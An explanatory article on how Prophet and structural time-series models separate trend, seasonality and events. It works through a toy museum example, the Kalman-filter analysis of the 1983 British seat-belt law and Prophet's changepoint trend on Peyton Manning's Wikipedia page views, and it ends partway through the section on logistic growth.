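# Prophet and structural time-series models: how they separate trend from seasonality, and where they fail on event-driven series

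## Trend, seasonality and events: the basic idea of decomposition

Prophet and structural time-series models forecast a time series, which is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales or a country's monthly road deaths. Both split the series into components, extend each component into the future, and add the results together. Facebook released Prophet as open-source software in 2017, but structural models are older. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began using them in the late 1980s for state labour-force figures and in March 2024 for the national count of unemployment claims, according to its paper *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*.

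The equation underneath both methods, in its simplest form, is

y(t) = trend(t) + seasonality(t) + events(t) + noise(t)

where y(t) is the measurement at time t. The trend is the slow movement of the series. It has a level (its current height) and a slope (how much it rises or falls per period). Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a fixed and known length of time, such as a week or a year. The event term holds the effects of particular occurrences, and noise is whatever remains.

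Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition, and that in practice both are just smoothed versions of the data. Many textbooks leave out the event term. For example, the decomposition in OTexts' *Time series components*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, has only a trend, a seasonal part and a remainder, so an event has to end up in one of those three. Forcing events into these components causes much of the trouble with event-driven series, whose large movements come mainly from irregular events.

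### Splitting a series by hand

Suppose a small museum counts its visitors for two weeks and lets everyone in free on the second Thursday. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Day | Visitors | Trend | Seasonality | Event | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 81 | 100 | −20 | 0 | +1 |
| Tue | 89 | 101 | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| Wed | 93 | 102 | −10 | 0 | +1 |
| Thu | 103 | 103 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
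| Fri | 103 | 104 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sat | 132 | 105 | +25 | 0 | +2 |
| Sun | 120 | 106 | +15 | 0 | −1 |
| Mon | 86 | 107 | −20 | 0 | −1 |
| Tue | 100 | 108 | −10 | 0 | +2 |
| Wed | 98 | 109 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| Thu (free entry) | 152 | 110 | 0 | +42 | 0 |
| Fri | 112 | 111 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Sat | 135 | 112 | +25 | 0 | −2 |
| Sun | 129 | 113 | +15 | 0 | +1 |

Only the visitor counts are data, so we have to estimate the components from them. For the trend, we leave out the free Thursday and compare each other day with the same day a week earlier. The six differences are 5, 11, 5, 9, 3 and 9, which average 7 a week, or 1 a day. We set the height of the trend line by placing the first week's average of 103 at its middle day, Thursday. We then subtract the trend from every count and average the remainders by weekday. The two Mondays, for example, give −19 and −21, so the Monday effect is −20. The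 free Thursday is 42 above the sum of its trend and usual weekday effect. We attribute all 42 to the event, setting that day's noise to zero by convention. With only one free day, we can't tell how many of those 42 visitors came for the free entry and how many would have come anyway.

The analyst also requires the seasonal effects to add up to zero over the week. Otherwise, one could add 10 to every day's effect, subtract 10 from the trend, and fit the data equally well. *Time Series Decomposition*, part of MathWorks' Matlab documentation, gives this as the reason for assuming that seasonal effects fluctuate around zero.

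If we don't know about the free entry, the same exercise gets both the trend and the weekly pattern wrong. The weekly averages are 103 and 116, so the trend seems to rise by 13 a week when it really rises by 7. Thursday also seems to have a seasonal effect of +18, when it has none. Both errors carry into the forecast for the third Thursday, which becomes 129 + 18 = 147 instead of the 117 given by the components in the table.

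Official statisticians face this problem every month when they publish seasonally adjusted figures, which are the data minus the seasonal component. US construction employment rose by 698,000 between February and August 2019, mostly because of the weather; after adjustment, the rise was 85,000. *The challenges of seasonal adjustment during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics re-estimates many of its seasonal patterns with the newest data to keep up with slowly changing habits. This risks mistaking a one-off event for a change in the season. The bureau's usual remedy is to label unusual months as outliers and exclude them from the seasonal estimate, much as the museum set aside its free Thursday, but someone has to decide which months are unusual.

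### Additive and multiplicative seasonality

The museum's Saturdays bring 25 extra visitors however popular the museum is. That is additive seasonality. If Saturdays instead bring 25% more, the seasonality is multiplicative, and the equation becomes a product:

y(t) = trend(t) × seasonality(t) × noise(t)

with seasonal factors that vary around one. At a trend of 100 the two versions agree on 125 visitors for a Saturday. At a trend of 400 the additive version gives 425 and the multiplicative version 500. OTexts recommends the additive form when the seasonal swings keep their size as the level changes, and the multiplicative form when they grow in proportion to it, which is common in economic data.

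A logarithm turns the product into a sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In natural logarithms, a Saturday at trend 100 is 4.61 + 0.22, and a Saturday at trend 400 is 5.99 + 0.22. The Saturday effect is now 0.22 at every level, so a method built for sums can handle it. *Transformation and Trend-Seasonal Decomposition*, a paper on the US Census Bureau's site, shows that converting the components back to the original scale biases them systematically. Averaging can cause such a bias. For example, the mean of 50 and 200 is 125, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100. Zeros are also a problem, since zero has no logarithm.

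The choice between additive and multiplicative forms can matter a great deal when an event changes the level. Suppose unemployment claims in a given week usually run a fifth below the year's average. At a normal level of 200,000, the seasonal correction is 40,000. If a shock raises the level to a million, the multiplicative correction grows to 200,000, although the seasonal pattern has not changed. The US Department of Labor, in *Revision to Seasonal Adjustment Factors* (2020), announced a switch to additive factors for its weekly claims figures on 3 September 2020. The headline figure then fell from 1,011,000 to 881,000, in a week when the unadjusted count rose to 833,352. Haver Analytics, in *New seasonal adjustment complicates U.S. state claims data*, recalculated the figures with one method throughout and found an increase. In the published history, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now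 uses additive adjustment from the week ending 21 March 2020 to the week ending 19 June 2021, and multiplicative adjustment before and after, because its tests favour the multiplicative form in normal times.

### What the forecaster knows about an event

For forecasting, what is known about an event at the forecast origin matters more than what the event is. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecast may use, and the horizon is the time from then to the date being forecast.

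A public holiday is scheduled and recurring, so the forecaster knows its future dates and can estimate roughly how large its effect is from earlier years. Easter moves between March and April, so a yearly pattern tied to the date will not capture its effect, but an event indicator (a variable equal to 1 at Easter and 0 otherwise) will. A law taking effect on a known day is scheduled but new. The forecaster can enter the date, but the series contains no earlier instance from which to estimate the effect, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as a similar law abroad or an expert's guess. A disaster or a viral story is unscheduled, so the forecaster knows neither its date nor the size of its effect in advance.

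Once an unscheduled event has happened, and the forecast origin has moved past it, the difficulty changes. The data now contain the first part of the effect, and the open question is how long it will last. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, gave a compact way to write down the possibilities. They had in mind what they called nonrepetitive events, such as a new regulation or a disaster. Let the event add an amount ω on the day it strikes, and let its effect k days later be

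ω × δᵏ

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the effect fades. Take ω = 100 extra visitors.

- With δ = 0 the series gains 100 on one day and nothing afterwards. This is a spike. (A spike may also last a second period.)
- With δ = 0.7, the value Chen and Liu recommend for detecting temporary changes, the gains run 100, 70, 49, 34 and so on, and after ten days about 3 remain. This is a burst.
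- With δ = 1 the series gains 100 a day for good. This is a level shift.

Chen and Liu also allow for a shock that affects later values through the series' dependence on its own past, and they approximate more complicated responses by combining the types. Their procedure searches the series for the dates and types of outliers, estimates all the effects together, and refits the model, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. This works for past outliers, but at the last observation the estimated effect is identical under every type, so the type can't be identified from the data. If today's count is 100 too high, tomorrow's excess could be 0, 70 or 100, depending on the type. A forecaster who has to choose a type today must use knowledge from outside the series.

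### Explaining the past and forecasting the future

Decomposing past data and forecasting are different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Once it had data from both weeks, the museum could attribute exactly 42 extra visitors to its free Thursday. On the Wednesday evening before, it could only have forecast about 110 visitors plus the director's guess at the effect of free entry. Decomposition can use data from before and after a date, but a forecast can use only earlier data. It also needs a rule for carrying each component forward, including whether the slope continues, whether the weekly pattern holds and which events to expect.

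A chart in which a model's curve closely follows the history is therefore easy to misread. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, warns that such fitted values are often not true forecasts, because the model's parameters are estimated from all the data, including later dates. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a subtler version of the mistake, in which a researcher decomposes or smooths the whole series before splitting it into training and test sets, so the training data contain information from the test period.

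For most series of reasonable length, Hewamalage and colleagues prefer to test forecasts with a rolling origin. The tester makes a forecast from one date using only earlier data, moves the origin forward, forecasts again, and averages the errors. They note that if a level shift occurs after the test period and the data contain nothing like it, no model can anticipate it, and the rolling test will grossly underestimate future errors.

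### Rival methods and ways of keeping score

Two older families of methods are the usual alternatives. Exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, keeps running estimates of a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern (University of New Mexico, *Exponential smoothing*). Smoothing parameters control how fast each estimate changes. In the simplest version, the new level is a weighted average of the latest observation and the old level. If the observation has a weight of 0.3, an old level of 100 and an observation of 150 give a new level of 115. With that weight, a spike moves the forecast by 30% of its height, and the error then fades as ordinary data come in.

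ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. If the series drifts, ARIMA instead predicts the changes from one period to the next and adds them to the last observed value. It has no separate trend or seasonal component to inspect.

Any of these should beat forecasts that require no modelling. The naive forecast repeats the last value, so on the museum's second Sunday it gives 129 for Monday. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last season and gives 86, much closer to the 94 that the components imply. For the following Thursday, though, it gives 152, because it repeats the effect of the previous Thursday's free entry. These baselines can be hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that the naive forecast is in theory the best one for a random walk,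 a series whose every change is unpredictable, and that any apparent improvement on it is luck.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the size of each error as a percentage of the actual value. A forecast of 100 is 25% wrong if 80 people come and 20% wrong if 125 come, so the MAPE over those two days is (25 + 20) / 2 = 22.5%. MAPE is undefined when an actual value is zero, and it penalizes high forecasts more than low ones. Forecasting 100 when 10 come is a 900% error, while forecasting 10 when 100 come is a 90% error. On a series of quiet days and sudden bursts, MAPE therefore favors models that always forecast low.

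Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed scaled errors as the standard instead. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the model's average absolute error by the average absolute error of a naive forecast over the training data. From the museum's first week to its second, the seasonal naive forecast missed by 13 visitors on average, so a model that misses by 6.5 scores 6.5 / 13 = 0.5. A score below 1 means the model's average error is smaller than the baseline's was in training. Events affect this score too. Without the free Thursday, the baseline's average miss would have been 7, and the same model would have scored 0.93. A forecast for next month can also score far above 1 simply because the baseline's errors come from forecasting only one step ahead.

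A single-number forecast can be given a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The usual 95% interval, as in teaching notes from Çankaya University, is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error. For a forecast of 117 and a standard deviation of 4, that is 117 ± 7.8, or about 109 to 125. Intervals are wider for forecasts further ahead. For the naive forecast, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a standard deviation of 4 at one step becomes 8 at four steps.

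Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. If 80 of 100 outcomes fall inside a model's 95% intervals, its coverage is 80%, and the intervals are too narrow. The formula takes its standard deviation from past errors, so small past errors produce a narrow interval. With the same standard deviation of 4 and no allowance for free entry, the museum's interval for the second Thursday would have run from about 102 to 118, but 152 people came.

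## Structural models and the British seat-belt law

From 31 January 1983, drivers and front-seat passengers in British cars and light vans had to wear a seat belt. After years of argument, Parliament had agreed only to a three-year trial, after which the law would lapse unless both Houses voted to keep it. The Commons debated it in January 1986. According to Hansard's *Seat Belts*, the official record, at most 40% of drivers and front passengers wore belts before the law, and about 95% did as soon as it took effect. Simply comparing 1982 with 1983 would not show how many casualties this increase prevented, because road casualties follow a strong seasonal pattern, vary with petrol prices and drift over the years.

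The Department of Transport asked James Durbin, a statistician at the London School of Economics, for an independent assessment. ARIMA was then the dominant method, but Durbin had become convinced that structural models were better for applied work, and he took on the project with his colleague Andrew Harvey, who was developing them. The project led to a government report and a journal article (Harvey and Bartholomew, 2016, *James Durbin*). The article, *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986), estimates the change in casualties for several groups of road users and compares the structural approach with the ARIMA-based one.

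Their data are now a standard teaching example. R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* describes a version with monthly counts of car drivers killed or seriously injured, matching counts for front and rear passengers, the distance driven, the price of petrol, and an indicator of whether the law was in force. The series covers the 192 months from January 1969 to December 1984. A normal month before the law had roughly 1,600 driver casualties. The data are public, and the estimates below come from refitting the model to them.

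### A level that moves

The simplest structural model is the local level model. It has two equations:

y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + ξ(t)

Here y(t) is the measurement, μ(t) is the level, ε(t) is the noise, and ξ(t) is the random change in the level from one month to the next. The noise and the changes in level are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ²ε and σ²ξ. Commandeur, Koopman and Ooms (2011), in *Statistical Software for State Space Methods*, compare the level to the intercept of an ordinary regression, except that the level can change every month.

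Noise affects only one month, while a step in the level carries over into every later month. When a month comes in unexpectedly high, the two variances determine how much of the surprise the model treats as lasting. If σ²ξ is zero, the level never moves, and the best forecast is the average of all the data. If σ²ε is zero, every movement is lasting, and the naive forecast is best. Most series lie between these extremes, and the signal-to-noise ratio, q = σ²ξ/σ²ε, measures where they lie.

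A worked example for statespacer, a package for the statistical language R, estimates these variances for the logarithm of the driver series, in a model that also includes seasonality, petrol prices and the law. The noise variance is 0.00379 and the level variance is 0.000268. Their square roots are 0.062 and 0.016. Small differences in logarithms are approximately proportions, so the noise in a typical month is about 6% and the level moves by about 1.6% a month. Over a year, the level's steps accumulate to about 1.6% × √12, or 5.7%. Fixing the level variance at zero almost doubles the estimated noise variance, to 0.0074, because the model then treats the slow drift in casualties as noise.

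### A slope that moves

The local linear trend model adds a slope, ν(t), which also changes at random:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + ν(t) + ξ(t)

ν(t+1) = ν(t) + ζ(t)

If the level is 1,600 casualties and the slope is −5 a month, next month's level will be 1,595 plus a random step. The new disturbance, ζ(t), has its own variance, σ²ζ. If both trend variances are zero, the trend is a straight line and the model reduces to ordinary regression on time. If only σ²ζ is zero, the level still takes random steps, but its average drift per month is constant. If only σ²ξ is zero, the trend is a smooth curve that can bend but not jump.

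Adding a slope is risky because the forecast extends it indefinitely. If σ²ζ is large, a few months of falling casualties can produce a forecast of continued decline. The British driver series did not need a slope. Commandeur and Koopman (2007), in *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis*, tried the local linear trend on it with fixed and with changing slopes, concluded that it was not the right model, and illustrated the model with annual road deaths in Finland instead.

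### A seasonal pattern that moves

The seasonal component comes in two forms. The dummy form keeps one effect for each month of the year and links them by the rule that they should roughly cancel out:

γ(t+1) = −[γ(t) + γ(t−1) + … + γ(t−10)] + ω(t)

Any twelve consecutive effects therefore add up to ω(t), a disturbance with mean zero and variance σ²ω. If that variance is zero, the effects add up to zero and repeat unchanged every year, as the museum's weekday effects did every week. Otherwise the pattern changes over time. For example, a disturbance of +0.02 raises one month's effect by 0.02 and lowers the next month's by 0.02, and both changes recur every year unless later disturbances undo them.

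The trigonometric form builds the pattern from waves. For monthly data there are six, which complete between one and six cycles a year. The model describes the slowest wave by two numbers, its current height γ₁ and a companion γ₁*, and turns the pair by 30 degrees each month:

γ₁(t+1) = 0.866 γ₁(t) + 0.5 γ₁*(t) + disturbance

γ₁*(t+1) = −0.5 γ₁(t) + 0.866 γ₁*(t) + disturbance

The constants are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees. If this wave peaks at 0.1 in December, when its companion is zero, then without disturbances it falls to 0.087 in January, 0.05 in February, zero in March and −0.1 in June. The next four waves work the same way but cycle faster. The sixth only switches sign each month, so it needs one number instead of two, which brings the total to eleven. The dummy form also needs eleven, since the twelfth monthly effect follows from the others. With all disturbances at zero, the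 two forms can describe the same patterns. But a disturbance to the slowest wave shifts months across the whole year, while a disturbance in the dummy form shifts two neighbouring months.

Peng and Aston (2007), in *The SSM Toolbox for Matlab*, used the trigonometric form for the drivers and estimated a seasonal variance of 0.00000116. Its square root is about 0.001, so the seasonal pattern hardly changed in sixteen years. A small seasonal variance helps when an event affects the series, because a model with a large one would treat part of an unusually quiet February as a change in the seasonal pattern and lower its forecast for the following February.

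In his 1989 book on forecasting, Harvey used the name "basic structural time series model" for a model with a level, a slope and an evolving season. Peng and Aston use the same name for their version, which has no slope.

### The law as a variable

To measure the effect of the law, we add two terms to the equation:

y(t) = μ(t) + γ(t) + β x(t) + λ w(t) + ε(t)

The regressor x(t) is the logarithm of the petrol price, and w(t) is the event indicator for the law, equal to 0 up to January 1983 and 1 from February 1983, the 170th month. The coefficient λ is the effect of the law. The model treats β and λ as unobserved quantities like the level, but with variances of zero, so they stay constant. With the level and the eleven seasonal numbers, there are fourteen quantities to estimate each month.

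Commandeur and colleagues give three shapes for an indicator. A pulse equals 1 in a single period and fits a spike. A step equals 1 from the event onwards and fits a level shift. A slope indicator equals 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and so on, and fits an event that changes the trend's rate of growth. The forecaster has to choose the shape, and the choice matters because each shape assumes a different course for the effect. The step used for the seat-belt law assumes that the full effect arrived in the first month and never faded. That assumption is reasonable here because roadside observers saw belt-wearing jump to 95% immediately and stay there.

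### How the Kalman filter updates the estimates

We observe only casualties, petrol prices and the date of the law. The Kalman filter estimates everything else, one month at a time. Engineers first used it to track the position and velocity of ships, aircraft and rockets from noisy measurements, including on Apollo 11. Estimating a level and a slope is a problem of the same form.

For the local level model, the filter starts each month with two numbers: a, the current estimate of the level, and P, the variance of the error in that estimate. It updates them in three steps.

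1. Predict. The forecast for the month is a.
2. Compare. When the observation arrives, compute the forecast error v = y − a. Its expected variance is F = P + σ²ε, because the forecast can miss through a wrong level or through noise.
3. Correct. Move the estimate by a fraction K = P/F of the error, so that the new level is a + Kv. The fraction K is the gain. The correction reduces the variance to P(1 − K), and σ²ξ is then added to it because the level may move before the next month.

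The table below shows three updates with invented numbers. The noise variance is 100 and the level variance is 10, so q = 0.1. We start with an estimated level of 100 and P = 100.

| Month | Forecast a | P | Observed y | Error v | Gain K | Corrected level | P for next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 112 | +12 | 0.50 | 106 | 60 |
| 2 | 106 | 60 | 98 | −8 | 0.38 | 103 | 47.5 |
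| 3 | 103 | 47.5 | 115 | +12 | 0.32 | 106.9 | 42.2 |

An error of 12 moves the level by 6 in the first month but by only 3.9 in the third, because the estimate of the level is more reliable by then. The gain depends only on the variances, not on the observations.

The gain keeps falling, but not to zero. Each observation reduces the uncertainty about the level, and each random step adds some back, and P settles where the two balance. To find this point, let p = P/σ²ε be the settled variance relative to the noise. The gain is then p/(p + 1), and the balance condition is

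p = p/(p + 1) + q

Multiplying both sides by p + 1 gives p² = qp + q, whose positive solution is

p = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2

For q = 0.1, p is (0.1 + √0.41)/2 = 0.37, and the gain is 0.37/1.37, or about 0.27. For the British drivers, q is 0.000268/0.00379 = 0.071, and the gain is about 0.23. The gain approaches 1 as q grows.

### The link to exponential smoothing

Once the gain has settled, the correction step is

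new level = a + K(y − a) = K × y + (1 − K) × a

This is exactly simple exponential smoothing, with the gain as the smoothing parameter. With a gain of 0.27, the latest observation has a weight of 0.27 in the forecast, the one before it 0.20, then 0.14, 0.10 and so on. We can also calculate the ratio from the gain, using q = K²/(1 − K). The weight of 0.3 in the earlier smoothing example is right for a series with q = 0.13.

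The two methods therefore give the same forecasts. A one-month spike, for example, moves the level by the same fraction of its height under either method. But the structural model has practical advantages. Its gain is higher at the start, when little is known. It also gives an error variance with each forecast, and it can include a seasonal pattern, a regressor or the effect of a law as extra terms.

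The variances come from the same calculation. For any trial values of σ²ε, σ²ξ and σ²ω, the filter produces a series of forecast errors v and their expected variances F. The software searches for the values that maximise

−½ Σ [log(2πF) + v²/F]

which is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density of the observed series under the model. If the trial variances are too small, the errors are larger than expected and v²/F becomes large. If they are too large, log F does. Afterwards, the analyst checks the standardised errors, v/√F. According to Commandeur and colleagues, they should be independent of one another, have a constant variance and follow a normal distribution, in that order of importance.

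### Forecasts and their intervals

The filter treats future months as missing observations, so it skips the correction step and continues predicting. In a local level model, the forecast stays at the last estimated level. If the model has a slope, the forecast also changes by the slope's latest value each month, and a seasonal component repeats its latest pattern. The forecaster has to supply future values for event indicators and regressors. This is easy for the seat-belt law, because w(t) stays at 1 as long as the law is in force, but a model that includes petrol prices needs a forecast of those prices.

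For a local level model with a settled gain, the variance of the forecast error h months ahead is

Kσ²ε + hσ²ξ + σ²ε

The forecast error combines the error in the estimated current level, the changes the level may undergo before the forecast month, and the noise in that month. For British drivers, the estimates give a standard deviation of 0.070 at one month and 0.089 at twelve, leaving aside the small uncertainty in the seasonal and petrol terms. After conversion from logarithms, the 95% interval runs from 13% below the forecast to 15% above it at one month, and from 16% below to 19% above at twelve. Intervals widen much faster in a model with a slope, because an error in the slope is multiplied by the number of months ahead.

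These intervals are calculated as if the estimated variances were exact. They cover only the kinds of movement in the equations, so they do not allow for events that the forecaster has not listed.

### The estimated effect

Statespacer and the toolbox by Peng and Aston both estimate λ for drivers at −0.238. The model works in logarithms, so the law multiplied driver casualties by e^(−0.238) = 0.79. This is a 21% reduction, or about 340 fewer casualties in a month that would otherwise have had 1,600. The coefficient for petrol prices is −0.29, so a 10% rise in price went with about 3% fewer casualties.

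A rough calculation puts the 95% interval around the 21% estimate at a reduction of between 14% and 28%. Estimating λ in effect means comparing the level just before the law with the level just after. The data up to January 1983 give the earlier level with an error variance of Kσ²ε, or 0.00088. The data from February 1983 onwards, read backwards, give the later level with about the same variance. The level's ordinary random step between the two months adds 0.00027. The total variance is 0.0020, so the standard error of λ is about 0.045. This slightly understates the uncertainty, because it treats the seasonal pattern and the petrol effect as known.

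More data would hardly have narrowed the interval. By the same calculation, the standard error was 0.046 after six months with the law, and another century of data would lower it only to 0.045. Casualties from years later add little information about the level in February 1983, because the level has changed since.

The statespacer example also fits a model with a fixed level, which gives an estimated reduction of 18%. The standard error would be about √(0.0074 × (1/169 + 1/23)) = 0.019, less than half the previous figure, because the formula treats the 169 months before the law and the 23 months after it as repeated measurements of two constants. If the level drifts, as the data suggest, that assumption is wrong and the standard error is too small.

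Among passengers, the law covered only those in front, so rear passengers provide a useful comparison. The statespacer example models both groups together, with petrol prices and distance driven as regressors. It estimates a 29% reduction for front passengers, with a 95% interval from 21% to 35%, and a 0.1% increase for rear passengers, with an interval from a 10% reduction to an 11% increase. Peng and Aston fitted a similar model to the same data but assumed that the law had no effect on rear passengers, and they estimated a 26% reduction for front passengers. This defensible change in assumptions moved the estimate by three percentage points.

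### Why the date mattered

If the analyst had not known about the law and had left out the indicator, the forecast for February 1983 would have been about 27% too high, and the outcome would probably have fallen below the 95% interval. With a gain of 0.23, the level would then have absorbed 23% of the change after one month, 55% after three and 80% after six. The forecasts would have recovered within a year, but the analyst would have seen only a gradual, unexplained fall in the level, with no estimate of the law's effect.

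The other estimates would also have been worse. A fall of 0.238 is more than fourteen times the typical monthly step in the level. Spread over the whole series, it would have roughly doubled the estimated level variance, and the filter would then have reacted more strongly to ordinary noise in all the other months.

An analyst can search for the date of a change afterwards, but still has to work out the cause. *fastcpd* (2024), which presents a fast method for finding changes in a series, applies it to the driver casualties without supplying any dates and finds two changes. It suggests that the seat-belt law explains one and a 1973–74 rule making helmets compulsory for motorcyclists explains the other. I doubt that the helmet rule reduced casualties among car drivers, and the oil crisis of the same winter is a more likely cause.

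Knowing the law's start date did not make its effect predictable either. The law was new, so the filter had to start λ, the estimated effect, with an infinite variance. Official forecasts also did poorly. In 1977 a minister predicted that compulsory belts would save 1,000 lives a year. By 1982 the department's figure was 700 or fewer, and in the 1986 debate the government claimed that the law had prevented at least 200 deaths and 7,000 serious injuries.

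### Objections in Parliament

The most serious objection to the estimate was that other things had changed at the same time. An indicator that switches on in February 1983 picks up the effect of everything that began around then and lasted, and there was also a campaign against drink-driving in 1983, with new breath-testing machines and 23,000 more prosecutions. Gary Waller, a Conservative MP, complained that Durbin and Harvey had left this out. A seat-belt law gives no obvious reason for deaths to fall more at night, but Hansard records Waller telling the Commons that they had fallen by 23% between 10 pm and 4 am, against 3% at other times of day.

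The model cannot separate the effects of two causes that start together, but data on rear passengers help distinguish them. Less drunk driving should mean fewer crashes and so fewer casualties in the back seat too, but deaths and serious injuries there did not measurably change. The campaign against drunk driving is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 29% reduction among front passengers. It could still explain part of it, since the interval for rear passengers allows for a reduction of up to 10%.

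Other opponents argued that the law had moved the danger onto other people. John Adams of University College London held that belted drivers feel safer and take more risks, which endangers people outside the car. Ivan Lawrence, another Conservative MP, accepted that deaths had fallen by 18% among drivers and 25% among front passengers, but said deaths had risen by 27% among rear passengers, at least 14% among pedestrians and more than 40% among cyclists. Durbin and Harvey themselves found strong evidence of an increase in cyclists killed by cars, and called the rise in rear-passenger deaths an "unexplained mystery". They were reluctant to blame riskier driving, because that should also have increased serious injuries, and they saw no such increase.

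The critics replied that the injury figures were unreliable. According to the medical profession's own evidence, a "serious injury" could be anything from a broken finger to total paralysis, and 70% of injuries to cyclists went unreported. Deaths are counted far more accurately, but there are fewer of them, so random variation is larger relative to the count. For example, a monthly count that averages 9 has a standard deviation of about 3 from chance alone. The normal distribution also describes such small counts poorly. Harvey and Bartholomew trace Durbin's later work with Siem Jan Koopman on models for non-normal distributions to this project, whose data included the monthly number of van drivers killed.

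Other analyses of the time agreed about the effect on people wearing the belts. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* reports clear reductions among drivers and front passengers after allowing for trend, season and traffic. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* concludes that the changes for everyone else were within normal fluctuations. I find the evidence for a large benefit to front-seat occupants convincing, but the cyclist deaths remain a gap in the case for the law as a whole. The government did not share this reservation, and in December 1985 the minister, Lynda Chalker, told Parliament that a further study by Durbin and Harvey had confirmed the main report (Hansard, 1985). The law became permanent, and Harvey and Bartholomew write that the report strongly influenced that decision.

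## Prophet and Peyton Manning's Wikipedia page

Many examples in Prophet's documentation use daily views of the Wikipedia page for Peyton Manning, the American football player. Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, a copy of the package's quick-start guide, shows the data, which run from Monday 10 December 2007 to 20 January 2016 and cover 2,905 days, with another 59 missing. The page had about 14,600 views on the first Monday, 5,000 on the Tuesday and 3,600 on the Wednesday. Manning's games were mostly on Sundays, and many people looked him up afterwards.

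Sean Taylor and Ben Letham developed Prophet at Facebook and used the Manning data when they released it. Their launch post, *Prophet* (Taylor and Letham, 2017), describes the series they had in mind as having weekly and yearly patterns, holidays whose dates are irregular but known in advance, and trends that change when, for example, a company launches a product. Views of Manning's page behave similarly. They rise in the football season, peak on Sundays and Mondays, and jump when Manning appears in the play-offs, the knockout games that end the season.

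Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, the paper that describes the method, write the model as

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t)

where g(t) is the trend, s(t) is seasonality, h(t) is the effect of listed events and ε(t) is noise. In the Manning example, y(t) is the natural logarithm of the day's views, so an effect of 0.69, for example, doubles the views.

### A trend made of straight lines

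By default, Prophet's trend is a chain of straight lines joined end to end. Its slope can change only at certain dates, called changepoints. The formula is

g(t) = (k + Σδⱼ) × t + (m + Σγⱼ)

where both sums run over the changepoints up to time t. The starting slope is k, the starting height is m, and δⱼ is the change in slope at changepoint j. The last term, γⱼ, keeps the lines connected. Without it, a change of slope would pivot the whole line around its height on day 0, and the trend would jump at the changepoint.

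Suppose the trend starts at an offset of 50 and rises by 2 a day. By day 100 it has reached 50 + 2 × 100 = 250. The slope then falls to 0.5, a change of δ = −1.5. If the offset stayed at 50, the new line would be at 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 on that day, a drop of 150. For a changepoint at time s, the correction to the offset is γ = −s × δ, which here is −100 × (−1.5) = 150. This raises the offset to 200, so the new line begins at 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 250, where the old one ended.

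Prophet's trend can therefore change slope but cannot jump. In a structural model, a random step in the level can account for a lasting drop. Prophet can fit such a drop only if the trend falls steeply between two changepoints or the forecaster supplies a step indicator like the one for the seat-belt law.

### Where the slope can change

Users can choose the changepoints. Otherwise, according to Facebook's documentation, the software spreads 25 candidate changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history. For Manning's page, they fall about three months apart, with the last in mid-June 2014. The slope is constant for the remaining 19 months of data, and the forecast extends that slope.

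Leaving the last 20% of the history free of changepoints stops the trend from following brief fluctuations just before the forecast, but it also delays the response to real changes. If the slope changes at the end of an eight-year history, two more years must pass before the first 80% of the data includes that date. Until then, a single straight line fits the data on both sides of the change. In the British driver series, the last default candidate changepoint would fall in September 1981, 17 months before the seat-belt law. A user who knows about such a change can enter its date or extend the candidates to, say, the first 90% of the history.

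Twenty-five bends would let the trend follow a lot of noise, so Prophet restrains them with a prior, a probability distribution given to each slope change before the data are seen. It uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

p(δ) = (1/2τ) × exp(−|δ|/τ)

The average size of a slope change under this prior is τ, which defaults to 0.05. When fitting the model, the software penalizes a slope change of δ by |δ|/τ, so the change has to improve the fit by more than that to be worthwhile.

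A normal prior would instead give a penalty proportional to δ². Splitting one change of 0.2 into two changes of 0.1 would halve that penalty, which would encourage many small bends. Under the Laplace prior, the split does not change the penalty. The Laplace penalty also rises at a constant rate from zero, so a bend that would barely improve the fit stays at exactly zero. According to Facebook's documentation, most of the 25 candidate changepoints go unused in the Manning example.

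The value 0.05 applies to rescaled data. The software first divides the series by its largest absolute value and measures time as a fraction of the history (see *R/prophet.R*, in the source code of the R version). For Manning, the largest logged value is 12.85, or about 380,000 views in a day, and the history lasts 8.1 years. A slope change of 0.05 is therefore 0.05 × 12.85 / 8.1 = 0.08 a year, which changes the annual growth in views by about 8 percentage points. Raising τ makes the trend more flexible, and as τ approaches zero, the trend becomes a single straight line.

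### Growth with a ceiling

Some series approach a limit. A website can't have more users in a region than there are people with internet access, for example. For such cases, Prophet offers a logistic trend, an S-shaped curve:

g(t) = C / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here C is the capacity, k is the growth rate, and m is the time when the trend reaches half the capacity. With C = 1,000, k = 0.1 and m = 50, the trend is 119 on day 30, 500 on day 50, 881 on day 70 and 982 on day 90.

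The growth rate can change at changepoints, and m then needs a correction to keep the curve connected. At the first changepoint, s, it is

γ = (s − m) × (1 − old rate/new rate)

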